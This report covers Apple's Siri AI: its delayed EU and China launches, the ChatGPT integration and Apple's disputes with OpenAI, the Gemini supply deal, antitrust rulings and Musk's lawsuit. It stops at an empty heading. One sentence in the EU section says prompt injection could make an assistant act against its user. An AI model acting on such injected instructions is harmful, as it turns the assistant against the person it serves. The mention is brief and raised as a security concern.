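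The next day, the Commission denied that the DMA was the reason for the delay and said the decision was Apple's, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026). ABC News headlined its report *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). By August the Commission had also published a Q&A page with an account quite different from Apple's, according to Lefebvre (2026) in *Siri AI en Europe*.

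Both sides could be right in a narrow sense. The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, and Apple could launch it in the EU if it gave competitors the access regulators require, but it has chosen not to on those terms. The two sides disagree about how much access competitors should get, how soon, and with what protections.

Apple's security concern is legitimate, because prompt injection could make a rival assistant act against its user. But Siri AI is exposed to the same kind of attack, so the concern is a reason for careful controls on every assistant, not only those made by Apple's competitors.

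If Apple had launched in September 2026 under its own plan, rivals might not have had equal access until about March 2028. By then, many iPhone users could have settled on Siri. A secure intermediary may well take time to build, but Apple could have started work on one sooner. It had been planning the personalized Siri since at least June 2024, when the DMA was already in force.

EU users can run Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, which suggests that the Commission does not object to Siri AI itself. The Commission's DMA designations cover iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, so Apple can release the assistant on a Mac without giving rivals the same access. Siri AI on an Apple Watch, however, requires a paired iPhone that also has it.

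As a result, access to Siri AI depends on country, device and language. *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages* (Blake, 2026) reports that the October update brought Siri AI in French to iPhone owners in Canada. iPhone owners in France didn't get it, though people there can use it in French on a Mac. People in Germany can also use Siri AI on a Mac, but they have to set the computer to a supported language, and German isn't one yet.

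Relations between Apple and EU regulators have improved since June. Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on June 30, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple had accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively" in a June 8 statement, but in an October 26 statement quoted by Tsai, it said it was "working constructively with the EU" to find a path forward. Siri AI was still unavailable on EU iPhones that day, and Apple gave no date for its release.

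### China

Apple said in June 2026 that Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. Apple's October language plans did not include Simplified Chinese, which suggests that the company didn't expect to launch there before the end of the year.

China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public and has favored domestic models, so foreign companies usually need a Chinese partner. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones in China, but it's unclear whether the arrangement covers Siri AI.

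Besides a different language model, a Chinese version would probably need other servers for the hardest requests, because AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centers and Google Cloud has no region in mainland China. Without those servers, Apple would have to leave out the features that depend on them. Apple would also have to decide whether Private Cloud Compute could offer the same protections on the new servers, where a Chinese partner might supply the model and Chinese law would apply to the data.

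## ChatGPT in Siri and Apple's break with OpenAI

Siri AI can answer general questions with Apple's own models. The previous Siri could pass them to ChatGPT, under an agreement that Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024. The companies were on good terms then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Apple's headquarters for the announcement, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*. By October 2026, each company was accusing the other of benefiting from stolen secrets.

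### How Siri handed questions to ChatGPT

Apple released the feature in December 2024 and left it off by default. Once a user had turned it on, a request could go like this:

1. The user asks for something Siri can't do itself, such as planning a week of dinners from a photo of the fridge.
2. Siri offers to use ChatGPT and asks for permission to send the question and the photo.
3. If the user agrees, the phone sends both to OpenAI's servers.
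4. ChatGPT plans the dinners, and Siri displays the result as ChatGPT's answer.

Users could also ask for ChatGPT by name, though accounts differ on whether they had to. Apple said in 2024 that Siri would suggest ChatGPT when it might help, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a fallback for requests Siri couldn't handle. But according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report from May 2026, users had to include the word "ChatGPT" to get its answers. If Siri seldom suggested ChatGPT, users had to remember that the option existed, which would have kept usage low.

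ChatGPT received only the question and any files the user agreed to send. It could help plan a dinner, but it couldn't search the user's messages or calendar to find out when their mother's flight would land.

If a user sent ChatGPT a request without linking an account, Apple hid the phone's IP address from OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed not to store the request or train its models on it. If the user had linked a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary policies applied, so it could keep the conversation and, if the user's settings allowed, train on it. In both cases the request left Apple's system, and users had to rely on OpenAI's promises instead of the technical protections of Private Cloud Compute.

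### The terms of the 2024 deal

Apple's contract with OpenAI is secret, but some of its terms have become public. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple wasn't paying OpenAI, because Apple considered access to its customers worth at least as much as money. People could use ChatGPT in Siri for free, or buy a subscription through the iPhone's settings, in which case Apple took a share of the payment.

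OpenAI therefore had to pay for the computing behind every free answer and hope that enough people subscribed. Apple's share of those subscriptions isn't public. Its standard App Store commission is 30% in a subscriber's first year, which would leave OpenAI with $14 from a $20 monthly plan.

OpenAI also asked for two years of exclusivity, but Apple refused, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026). InternetUA reports that the contract let Apple add other products with similar functions. Two years of exclusivity from the December 2024 launch would have lasted until after the release of Siri AI. But it might not have blocked the Google agreement, since a promise to offer no other chatbot wouldn't necessarily stop Apple from using another company's technology in its own models.

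### How it differs from the Google deal

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Apple gets | A finished chatbot | Technology for building Apple's own models |
| Whose answer the user sees | ChatGPT's | Siri's |
| How a request gets there | The user turns the feature on and agrees to send the request | Siri's software chooses the model |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's servers | The device or Private Cloud Compute, partly in Google's data centers |
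| Personal data | Only what the user chooses to send | Whatever Siri selects as relevant |
| Reported payment | No fee from Apple, which takes a cut of subscriptions | About $1 billion a year from Apple |

OpenAI got its name in front of iPhone users and a chance to sell to them. Google gets neither from Siri, as far as anyone has reported, but Apple pays it. Siri also uses models built with Google's technology for everyday tasks as well as unusual questions, so that technology is involved in far more requests than ChatGPT.

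Apple could drop ChatGPT fairly easily, since Siri would lose only one optional source of answers. Replacing Google would be harder because Apple would have to find another model to train its smaller models and possibly another to base its largest one on.

### ChatGPT's place after January 2026

On the day it announced the Google deal, Apple told CNBC that it wasn't changing its agreement with OpenAI. The joint statement with Google doesn't mention ChatGPT. Keeping the agreement was consistent with the two companies' different roles, but OpenAI had little assurance from it, because a better Siri would pass fewer questions to ChatGPT even under the same contract.

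Apple had also said from the start that it wanted to offer more than one chatbot. At its 2024 developer conference, Craig Federighi named Gemini as one it might add. Apple's lawyers wrote in September 2025 that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025).

In the spring of 2026, the press expected iOS 27 to include a feature called Extensions, which would let people use chatbots such as Claude and Gemini through Siri alongside ChatGPT. Apple's settings had already used the heading "Extensions" since 2024, but listed only ChatGPT under it. MacRumors suggested that the new feature might promote ChatGPT better than the existing integration. That seems possible if Apple gives the chatbots a prominent place in the Siri app, though ChatGPT would have to share that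 place with its main competitors.

It's less clear how much of this Apple has released. In late September, after iOS 27 came out, InternetUA reported that the system's code contained ways for Siri to work with other companies' models, and potentially to use one in place of its own server model. But Apple hadn't yet presented these to users as a finished, general feature. Letting people replace the server model would go well beyond the 2024 arrangement, since the outside model could then do much of Siri's own work.

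If Gemini becomes an extension on the same terms as ChatGPT, Google will have two roles on the iPhone. Google would handle questions to the Gemini chatbot under its privacy policy. Questions that Siri sends to AFM 3 Cloud Pro would also go to a Google data center, but with the protections of Private Cloud Compute. Many users probably won't know the difference unless Apple makes it clear.

### OpenAI's complaints in May 2026

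By May 2026, OpenAI was considering legal action. One option was to send Apple a letter alleging breach of contract without filing a full lawsuit, and OpenAI still hoped to settle out of court. Its attempts to renegotiate had stalled, MacRumors reported. The two companies had held talks as recently as March, though the public court documents that mention the talks are partly redacted.

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to appear in more of Apple's apps and to have a better position within Siri. Its executives also thought Apple hadn't advertised the feature enough and that Siri showed less of each answer than the ChatGPT app did. An unnamed OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that Apple hadn't "even made an honest effort".

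The disappointment was also about money. OpenAI had thought the deal could bring in billions of dollars a year from subscriptions, and Apple had reportedly compared the opportunity to its search deal with Google. If OpenAI kept $14 a month from each subscriber, it would need about 12 million subscribers to make $2 billion a year. The settlement over Apple's Siri advertising covers 37 million iPhones, most of the US phones that could run Apple Intelligence in its first months. OpenAI could also sell to people in other countries and on iPads and Macs, but it would still have needed a very large share of Apple's customers to pay.

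The comparison with search was poor because Google is Safari's default search engine, while OpenAI got nothing from Siri until the user changed a setting. Google pays so much to be the default because most people don't change default settings.

It's hard to judge the breach-of-contract claim without the contract. OpenAI would have to show that Apple had broken a specific promise, for example about promotion or placement. The same unnamed executive said that Apple had asked OpenAI to "take a leap of faith and trust us", and that OpenAI hadn't known exactly how Apple would build ChatGPT into its products. This makes OpenAI's disappointment understandable, but also suggests that Apple may not have promised much in writing. OpenAI apparently didn't object to the lack of exclusivity.

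### The usage evidence in the September filing

OpenAI stated its disappointment on the record on September 23, 2026, in a lawsuit where it and Apple had been on the same side. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had sued both companies in August 2025, arguing that the ChatGPT deal broke antitrust law. OpenAI was asking the judge to rule before trial, according to *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026).

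OpenAI gave this chronology, which the Financial Times first reported:

- **June 2024:** OpenAI expects a "halo effect" from Apple's brand, as well as new subscribers.
- **January 2025:** A month after launch, the feature seems to be off to a slow start. OpenAI cuts its forecast of how many extra people will use ChatGPT each week.
- **Summer 2025:** OpenAI concludes that the integration is "dramatically underperforming", in words from the filing that TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* quotes.

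*Propadák jako alibi?* (Homola, 2026) reported that the key figures are blacked out in the public version, so the public still doesn't know how many people OpenAI expected to use ChatGPT through Siri, how many did, or how many subscribed. "Underperforming" describes a result relative to a forecast. If OpenAI had expected 50 million extra weekly users but gotten 10 million, for example, the feature would have badly underperformed despite reaching 10 million people.

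OpenAI partly blamed the multi-step setup, which many people never bothered with. Coverage of the filing also offers two other explanations. Mendes reports that people who had Apple Intelligence showed little interest in ChatGPT, while TechRadar reports OpenAI's claim that barely anyone was using Apple Intelligence at all. Low use of ChatGPT doesn't prove low use of Apple Intelligence, because somebody might rely on notification summaries every day and never turn on ChatGPT. The redacted figures might show which problem was larger.

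#### An estimate from the 2025 filings

An earlier argument in the same case suggests why usage was so low. Musk's lawyers had cited an estimate of 1.5 billion Siri requests a day to argue that the deal could give OpenAI a lot of valuable data. OpenAI replied that the relevant number was "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of that, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025. Only the latest iPhones had the feature, their owners had to opt in, and OpenAI could train on a request only if the user had linked an account.

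OpenAI didn't supply the fractions, but an example shows how quickly they shrink the total. Suppose a fifth of Siri requests come from supported phones, a fifth of those come from people who have turned on ChatGPT, and Siri passes on one in twenty of their requests:

1,500,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 3,000,000 requests a day

If a tenth of those came from linked accounts, OpenAI could train on at most 300,000 a day. These fractions are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower. But none of them is extreme, and the ones applied before account linking together remove 99.8% of the requests.

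#### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Low usage helps OpenAI in court, because if hardly anyone used ChatGPT through Siri, the deal can't have done much to shut out competitors. OpenAI also argued that its market share was falling at the time, as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's own chatbot, Grok, gained users, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026). Apple settled with Musk's side in September, but the claims against OpenAI continue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

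OpenAI made much the same complaint in May, outside the antitrust case, but it was then considering a claim against Apple that poor results would also have helped, so the complaint isn't independent support. The forecast cut is better evidence because OpenAI says it made the cut in January 2025, seven months before Musk's companies sued, when it had no such reason to understate the numbers. If internal documents from that month confirm the cut, it would be hard to dismiss the whole account as a legal strategy. OpenAI would also be taking a big risk by misleading a court about figures that the other side's lawyers can probably check.

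Usage was probably far below what OpenAI had hoped for, but it's less certain that Apple was to blame. Both companies knew in June 2024 that the feature would run only on recent devices, and OpenAI may have been too optimistic. People who liked ChatGPT could also use its own app, which showed fuller answers.

Apple defended the deal in the antitrust case by arguing that it had done nothing wrong in choosing OpenAI first. It also said that Musk's usage calculations "stretch logic", so it too had a legal interest in making the integration look small. Apple can reasonably answer OpenAI's complaints about the setup by pointing to its privacy promises, which it would break if a phone sent questions and photos to another company without asking. This explains why Apple asked for permission, but not why it would advertise the feature too little, if it did.

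### OpenAI's hardware and Apple's trade-secret suit

While the partnership was disappointing OpenAI, the company was preparing to compete with Apple in hardware. In May 2025 it bought io, the startup of former Apple design chief Jony Ive, for $6.4 billion. OpenAI's first device will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). People at OpenAI consider the speaker different from anything Apple is about to release, but it may still compete with HomeView, a $299 smart display with Siri AI that Apple introduced in the autumn of 2026.

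Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io and two of these former employees in federal court in California, alleging a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. The two are Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer. The alleged secrets concern product design, manufacturing, testing and suppliers. The lawsuit isn't about Siri or the ChatGPT agreement.

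Apple alleges, among other things, that:

- Liu used an Apple laptop to get at sensitive information after leaving the company;
- a former employee encouraged job applicants from Apple to bring proprietary information to their interviews;
- OpenAI tricked an Apple supplier into showing it a metal-finishing technique.

In August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

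OpenAI denies wanting or having Apple's secrets. In a blog post on August 4, it said Liu had looked up the information because current Apple employees asked for help finding it. Apple said it had raised its concerns in February and received no reply. OpenAI answered that Apple's lawyers had written to the wrong person "after confusing two Asian last names". Heisler (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, found the response incomplete because it didn't mention the supplier and casually dismissed the allegation about interviews. On August 5, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft and trying to stop its engineers from leaving.

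On October 14, OpenAI told the court that a person who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. OpenAI said this person had also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives, and it asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against OpenAI's own employees.

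At a hearing hours later, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information while the case continues. But he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store containing its secrets a "huge ask". That day OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). The agreement may have made at least part of the injunction unnecessary. It doesn't amount to an admission that OpenAI has stolen secrets, since a company without them could safely make the same promise.

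In the latest reported step, on October 28, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Apple has won several of these early disputes, but the court hadn't decided by then whether either company took the other's secrets.

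### Whether the dispute influenced the choice of Google

Nobody has produced evidence that the trade-secret dispute or ChatGPT's poor results in Siri led Apple to choose Google. The dates make the trade-secret dispute an unlikely cause. Apple was already testing a Google model in September 2025 and announced the deal in January 2026, a month before it says it first raised concerns with OpenAI. Apple could have had suspicions earlier, but none have been reported. Axios includes the Google deal in its timeline of the conflict without connecting the two.

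ChatGPT's weak results could have influenced Apple's choice, since OpenAI says they were clear by the summer of 2025, when Apple was comparing suppliers. But they would have been a poor reason to reject OpenAI's models, because the fact that people didn't turn on an optional chatbot is very little evidence of how well its model would work inside Siri.

OpenAI's hardware plans are the factor most likely to have influenced Apple's choice of supplier, since Apple was reportedly wary of them while it was deciding. They could help explain why Apple didn't pick OpenAI, but not why it picked Google over Anthropic.

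## Musk's objection and the competition law question

Elon Musk, who was already suing Apple over ChatGPT's place in Siri, objected to the Google deal on the day of its announcement, January 12, 2026. He wrote on X that it "seems like an unreasonable concentration of power for Google" because Google also has Android and the Chrome browser, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Slams Apple-Google AI Deal as 'Unreasonable' Power Grab* (2026).

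Musk has an obvious stake in this because his company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with both Gemini and ChatGPT. Grok wasn't among the models that Gurman named in his reports on Apple's 2025 tests, and Musk might well have had no objection if Apple had chosen it. That doesn't make him wrong, but his post was only one sentence long, so his argument needs more detail before anyone can judge it.

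### The case against the deal

Android and iOS together run nearly all the world's smartphones. Google makes Android and builds Gemini into it, and now it also helps Apple make the models behind Siri. Someone who buys an iPhone to avoid Google's AI will still use an assistant that Google helped build. Google can also distribute its AI through Chrome, the most widely used browser.

The deal also leaves fewer openings for Google's rivals. Any AI company can offer an iPhone app, but a built-in assistant has a much better position, and very few companies can offer that position. Google fills the one on its own devices and Samsung already uses Gemini, so Apple's was the most valuable one left. Besides Apple's money, Google gets a good way to find out where its model fails, because it has to make an assistant work for hundreds of millions of people.

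Google's search business makes the competition concern worse. Gurman reported that Apple judged Anthropic's model better, but that Google made more sense financially, partly because of Apple's search relationship with Google. A US court has found that Google kept its search monopoly illegally. If Gurman is right, that monopoly may have helped Gemini beat a better model in a different market. This seems to me the most troubling part of the argument, because it applies even if Google does nothing improper with Gemini.

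Both assistants may also make the same mistakes. Suppose Siri and Gemini each get 4% of health questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.16% of questions (0.04 × 0.04), so someone who gets a wrong answer from one can nearly always catch it by asking the other. But a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its errors along with its abilities. If Siri's models shared half of Gemini's errors, both assistants would be wrong on 2% of questions, and asking the other would catch only half the mistakes. Siri might also share Gemini's biases, such as a leaning on a political question.

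The argument overstates Google's reach in places. For example, Android phones sold in China generally come without Google's services, and Siri AI isn't available there.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that Apple trains and runs its own models. This is largely true of the four models that Amar Subramanya described in June 2026, which Apple trained partly on Gemini's outputs. Google can't change such a model once Apple has finished training it, so if Google altered Gemini to recommend YouTube more often, the models on people's iPhones wouldn't change.

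It's less clear how Apple made AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the hardest requests and runs in Google's data centers. But the servers there accept only software Apple has signed, so Google shouldn't be able to alter that model without Apple's agreement either.

That answers the worry that Google controls what Siri tells people, but it does little to limit Google's power over Apple. Apple trained its models on Google's chips, runs the largest one on Google's premises, and may want a newer Gemini to train its next generation of models. Google could ask for more money or withhold its newest models, unless the contract prevents it.

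Apple also limits the problem of shared errors by fine-tuning its models and deciding for itself how they should handle sensitive subjects. It hasn't published a comparison of its models' mistakes with Gemini's, so outsiders don't know how much this helps. They could make their own comparison by asking both assistants the same few thousand questions and counting how often both give the same wrong answer.

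Another reply is that Google gets no user data. This matters for competition as well as privacy, because data was central to how Google's search contracts harmed its rivals. More searches gave Google more information about what people wanted, which improved its results and attracted still more searches. If Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes, Google can't use Siri requests to improve Gemini in this way. I think this is the best reply, though as of October Apple hadn't announced all the tools outsiders would need to check the version of Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centers.

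Users can also get other chatbots from the App Store, where some do well without Apple's help. Liedtke (2025), in *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition*, notes that the AI apps of DeepSeek and Perplexity periodically reached the top of Apple's AI rankings in at least some countries after Apple made its deal with OpenAI. Siri offers less choice, since the option to add chatbots other than ChatGPT was still unfinished in late September. Even with more chatbots, the models Google helped build would handle most of Siri's tasks.

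The last reply is that Apple can change supplier. It used Intel's processors in Macs for about 15 years and then replaced them with its own, even though they were far more deeply integrated than Gemini is. But Apple would need an equally strong model, and it might not be allowed to keep the ones it trained with Gemini.

The replies weaken Musk's objection but don't fully answer it. Google doesn't seem to control Siri's answers or learn from Siri's users, but Apple can't easily replace Gemini for now.

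### What the search judgment forbids

US antitrust law mainly targets conduct, such as agreements that unreasonably restrain trade or improper ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, so power of this kind isn't illegal in itself. Courts have come closest to regulating Google's AI contracts in the government's case over search.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken the law by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Mehta (2025) explained in *United States v. Google LLC* that those defaults were the most efficient way to reach users, and Google's payments kept rivals from becoming the default. The contracts covered about half of all US searches. Rivals couldn't get enough queries to improve their own search engines, which made it harder for them to win users even where Google had no contract.

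Mehta then had to decide what Google must change. By the time he ruled, on September 2, 2025, chatbots had started to compete with search engines. He wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", according to PBS. Lima-Strong (2025) describes how heavily generative AI weighed in the decision, although hardly anyone expected it to matter when the government sued in 2020. The new competition was a reason to impose milder remedies on Google in search, but there was also a danger that Google would use the same kind of contracts to take over the chatbot market, so the ruling also restricts the Gemini app.

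The two sides disagreed about what the ruling meant and proposed competing versions of the final order, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). One disagreement was over AI, and in its brief Google (2025) called the government's proposals on generative AI products "vastly overbroad". Mehta opened the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* with the saying that the devil is in the details, and he issued the final judgment on December 5, 2025.

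For six years, Google may not:

- make exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app;
- license any of its apps on the condition that a company distributes or features one of those four products;
- share revenue for the placement of one app on the condition that a company also places another.

The U.S. Department of Justice set out these terms after the September ruling. Default agreements also can't last longer than a year, according to FindLaw, so rivals get a regular chance to bid. The final judgment added that Google can't make a Google Play license depend on a company distributing any Google generative AI product on devices sold in the US, according to Mealey's *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (2025). That rule protects makers of Android phones but doesn't help Apple, because iPhones don't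 have Google Play.

Google must also share some search data with competitors. But it can still pay for placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive, and it keeps Chrome and Android, the two products Musk named. The government had asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and, under some conditions, Android. Mehta said the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google hadn't used either product to impose the illegal restraints, according to MediaPost's *Google Barred From Exclusive Distribution, Must Share Data*.

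In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) considers this far too lenient. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, and wrote after another judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. He objects that two judges have found that Google broke the law without taking away the "competitive weapons" it used. He wasn't writing about Siri, but his point bears on Musk's because Google went into its negotiations with Apple with its search profits and its payments to Apple intact.

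### Why supplying a model is different

Under these rules, Google could pay Apple to make the Gemini chatbot an option in Siri. It couldn't insist that Apple drop ChatGPT, or make the payment depend on the placement of Google Search.

Under the January 2026 agreement, Apple is buying technology for its own product, not distributing the Gemini app or showing Gemini's answers to its users. The rules above are about placing Google's products in front of people, so the agreement appears to fall outside them. A lawyer might argue that Siri itself now distributes a Google AI product, but that would be difficult to establish while the models carry Apple's name and Google can't change them.

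| | Google as Safari's default search engine | Google as a supplier for Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google pays Apple | Apple reportedly pays Google |
| What users see | Google's results and ads | Siri's answers |
| What Google learns from users | What they search for and click on | Nothing, if the privacy protections work |
| What rivals lose | The easiest route to Safari's users | One very large customer |
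| Can users switch? | Yes, in the settings | They can use other chatbots, but can't replace the models behind Siri |

Most of these differences make the Gemini deal look less harmful. Companies often buy parts from competitors. Samsung, for example, has sold Apple screens for years while competing with the iPhone. But the difference in the last row makes the deal look more harmful, because users can switch away from Google Search in a few seconds but can avoid Google's part in Siri only by giving up Siri.

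Molla's *Tesla's Elon Musk says AI deal with Apple gives Google "unreasonable concentration"* suggests that the September ruling may have helped clear the way for the partnership. That is a plausible account of how the deal came about, but the ruling doesn't legally endorse it. Mehta approved non-exclusive payments for placement and wasn't asked to rule on a contract for supplying AI models.

The Gemini agreement could still break ordinary antitrust law, depending on terms that outsiders haven't seen. If Apple had promised not to buy models from anyone else for many years, Google's rivals could argue that the contract shut them out of an important part of the market.

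A very low price could also violate competition law, though US courts rarely accept this argument. The challenger has to show that the seller charged less than its costs and was likely to recover the losses later, once its rivals had weakened. The reported fee is far below what Anthropic reportedly wanted, but it isn't obviously below Google's costs, since Google had developed Gemini anyway. The answer could be different for Cloud Pro, because Google also has to provide the data centers that run it.

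If Google had offered Apple a bigger share of search revenue for choosing Gemini over Claude, it would have been using the profits of an illegally maintained monopoly to win business in a new market. The judgment might not cover this, because its rule on linked payments is about placing apps, but a court could still find it unlawful. This scenario is hypothetical, and the search relationship may have helped Google only because the companies were used to working together.

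### Regulators and the appeals

Unlike a large merger, a supply contract like this one generally doesn't need advance approval, so Apple and Google could begin work without asking a regulator. The most closely related government disputes are about other issues. The Justice Department's case against Google concerns search. Its 2024 suit against Apple accuses the company of monopolizing smartphones. The European Commission's dispute with Apple over Siri AI is about how much access rival assistants should get to the iPhone. If the Commission prevails, Grok or Claude could do much of what Siri does on iPhones in Europe, which would partly address Musk's objection there.

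Both sides have appealed in the search case. The government wants the federal appeals court in Washington to end the revenue sharing that Mehta allowed, and the states want a ban on payments for default status. The states argue that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

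Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding itself. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department agree that the matter is urgent and jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

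Neither outcome would directly cancel the Gemini agreement. If the government wins, Google may have to stop paying Apple for search, but Apple could still pay Google for models. If Google wins, the restrictions on contracts for the Gemini app would presumably end with the rest of the judgment. Google could then try to pay for exclusive placement of the Gemini app on phones, subject only to the general law. That would be much closer to the situation Musk described, since Google would have its technology inside Siri and exclusive placement for its own chatbot on the same phones.

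Meanwhile, the two sides are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the existing order. Google says enforcers want measures that go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Musk's lawsuit over ChatGPT

Musk's lawsuit against Apple concerns ChatGPT and is separate from his objection to Apple's deal with Google. X Corp., which runs his social network, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas on August 25, 2025, more than four months before Apple and Google announced their agreement. They asked for billions of dollars and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

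In their 61-page complaint they called the partnership "a tale of two monopolists joining forces". Their theory goes roughly like this:

1. Apple dominates smartphones, and OpenAI dominates chatbots.
2. Apple made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone, so OpenAI received requests from Siri users that no rival could get.
3. Those requests gave OpenAI data for improving ChatGPT, which made it harder for Grok and others to catch up.
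4. Apple then had a reason to favor ChatGPT in the App Store too. Musk's companies complained that X and Grok were missing from its "Must Have" section.
5. In return, Apple protected the iPhone from "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments and AI.

Someone who does nearly everything inside one app can switch to a cheaper phone without losing much. Musk has long wanted to turn X into such an app. By this account, Apple saw AI as an "existential threat" and worked with OpenAI to contain it.

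This is the weakest part of the theory. ChatGPT is a better candidate for a super app than Grok, and OpenAI had already recruited Jony Ive to work on a device that might compete with the iPhone. As Liedtke pointed out, the complaint doesn't mention the threat ChatGPT could pose to Apple. If Apple wanted to protect the iPhone from AI, it was strange to promote the company most likely to replace the iPhone. Apple might have misjudged OpenAI in 2024, and its trade-secret suit two years later doesn't prove the two companies never conspired.

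The data argument is stronger in principle, since it resembles what Mehta found in the search case. But the scale is smaller here, going by OpenAI's statement that few people used ChatGPT through Siri.

#### The defense and the early rulings

OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment". On September 30, 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss it, calling the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors. giga.law's *Apple Asks Judge to Dismiss xAI's Suit, Says OpenAI Deal Not Exclusive* (2025) reports that Apple's lawyers said the OpenAI deal wasn't exclusive. They also argued that Musk's companies were in effect demanding that Apple work with every chatbot, regardless of quality, safety or price, and that antitrust law doesn't require this.

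Apple is right that a company can usually choose its partners, and OpenAI's deal isn't illegal just because it came first. But courts can look at how an arrangement works in practice as well as at its wording, and ChatGPT remained the only chatbot in Siri for more than a year. It is unclear whether the deal kept rivals out or Apple simply hadn't added them yet. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke publicly in 2025 about discussions with Apple over adding Gemini, which suggests that the OpenAI deal didn't stop Apple from adding rivals.

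Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025, writing in a brief order that his decision wasn't a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News. MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.'s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reports that the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether anything is left for a jury.

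Musk's companies then asked for OpenAI's source code, arguing they needed it to answer any claim that Grok couldn't technically have worked in Siri. OpenAI replied that it had already handed over detailed information about the relevant interfaces. As a compromise, it proposed that either neither side would rely on source code or OpenAI would give up code-related arguments about technical infeasibility. Musk's companies rejected the offer.

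Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused their request on January 22, 2026. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) that the code wasn't relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that even if it were, Musk's companies hadn't shown that they had tried to get the information another way. He noted that the case already had more than 135 docket entries after less than five months, many about disputes like this one.

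The Google deal, announced ten days earlier, probably helps the defense, because it's hard to argue that OpenAI had shut every rival out of Apple's products when Apple was about to give one of those rivals a much larger role. Musk's companies could answer that Google was supplying models rather than a chatbot, and that Grok was still not integrated into Siri. They could also point out that a contract can harm competition for two years even if it later stops doing so.

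#### The settlement with Apple and the case against OpenAI

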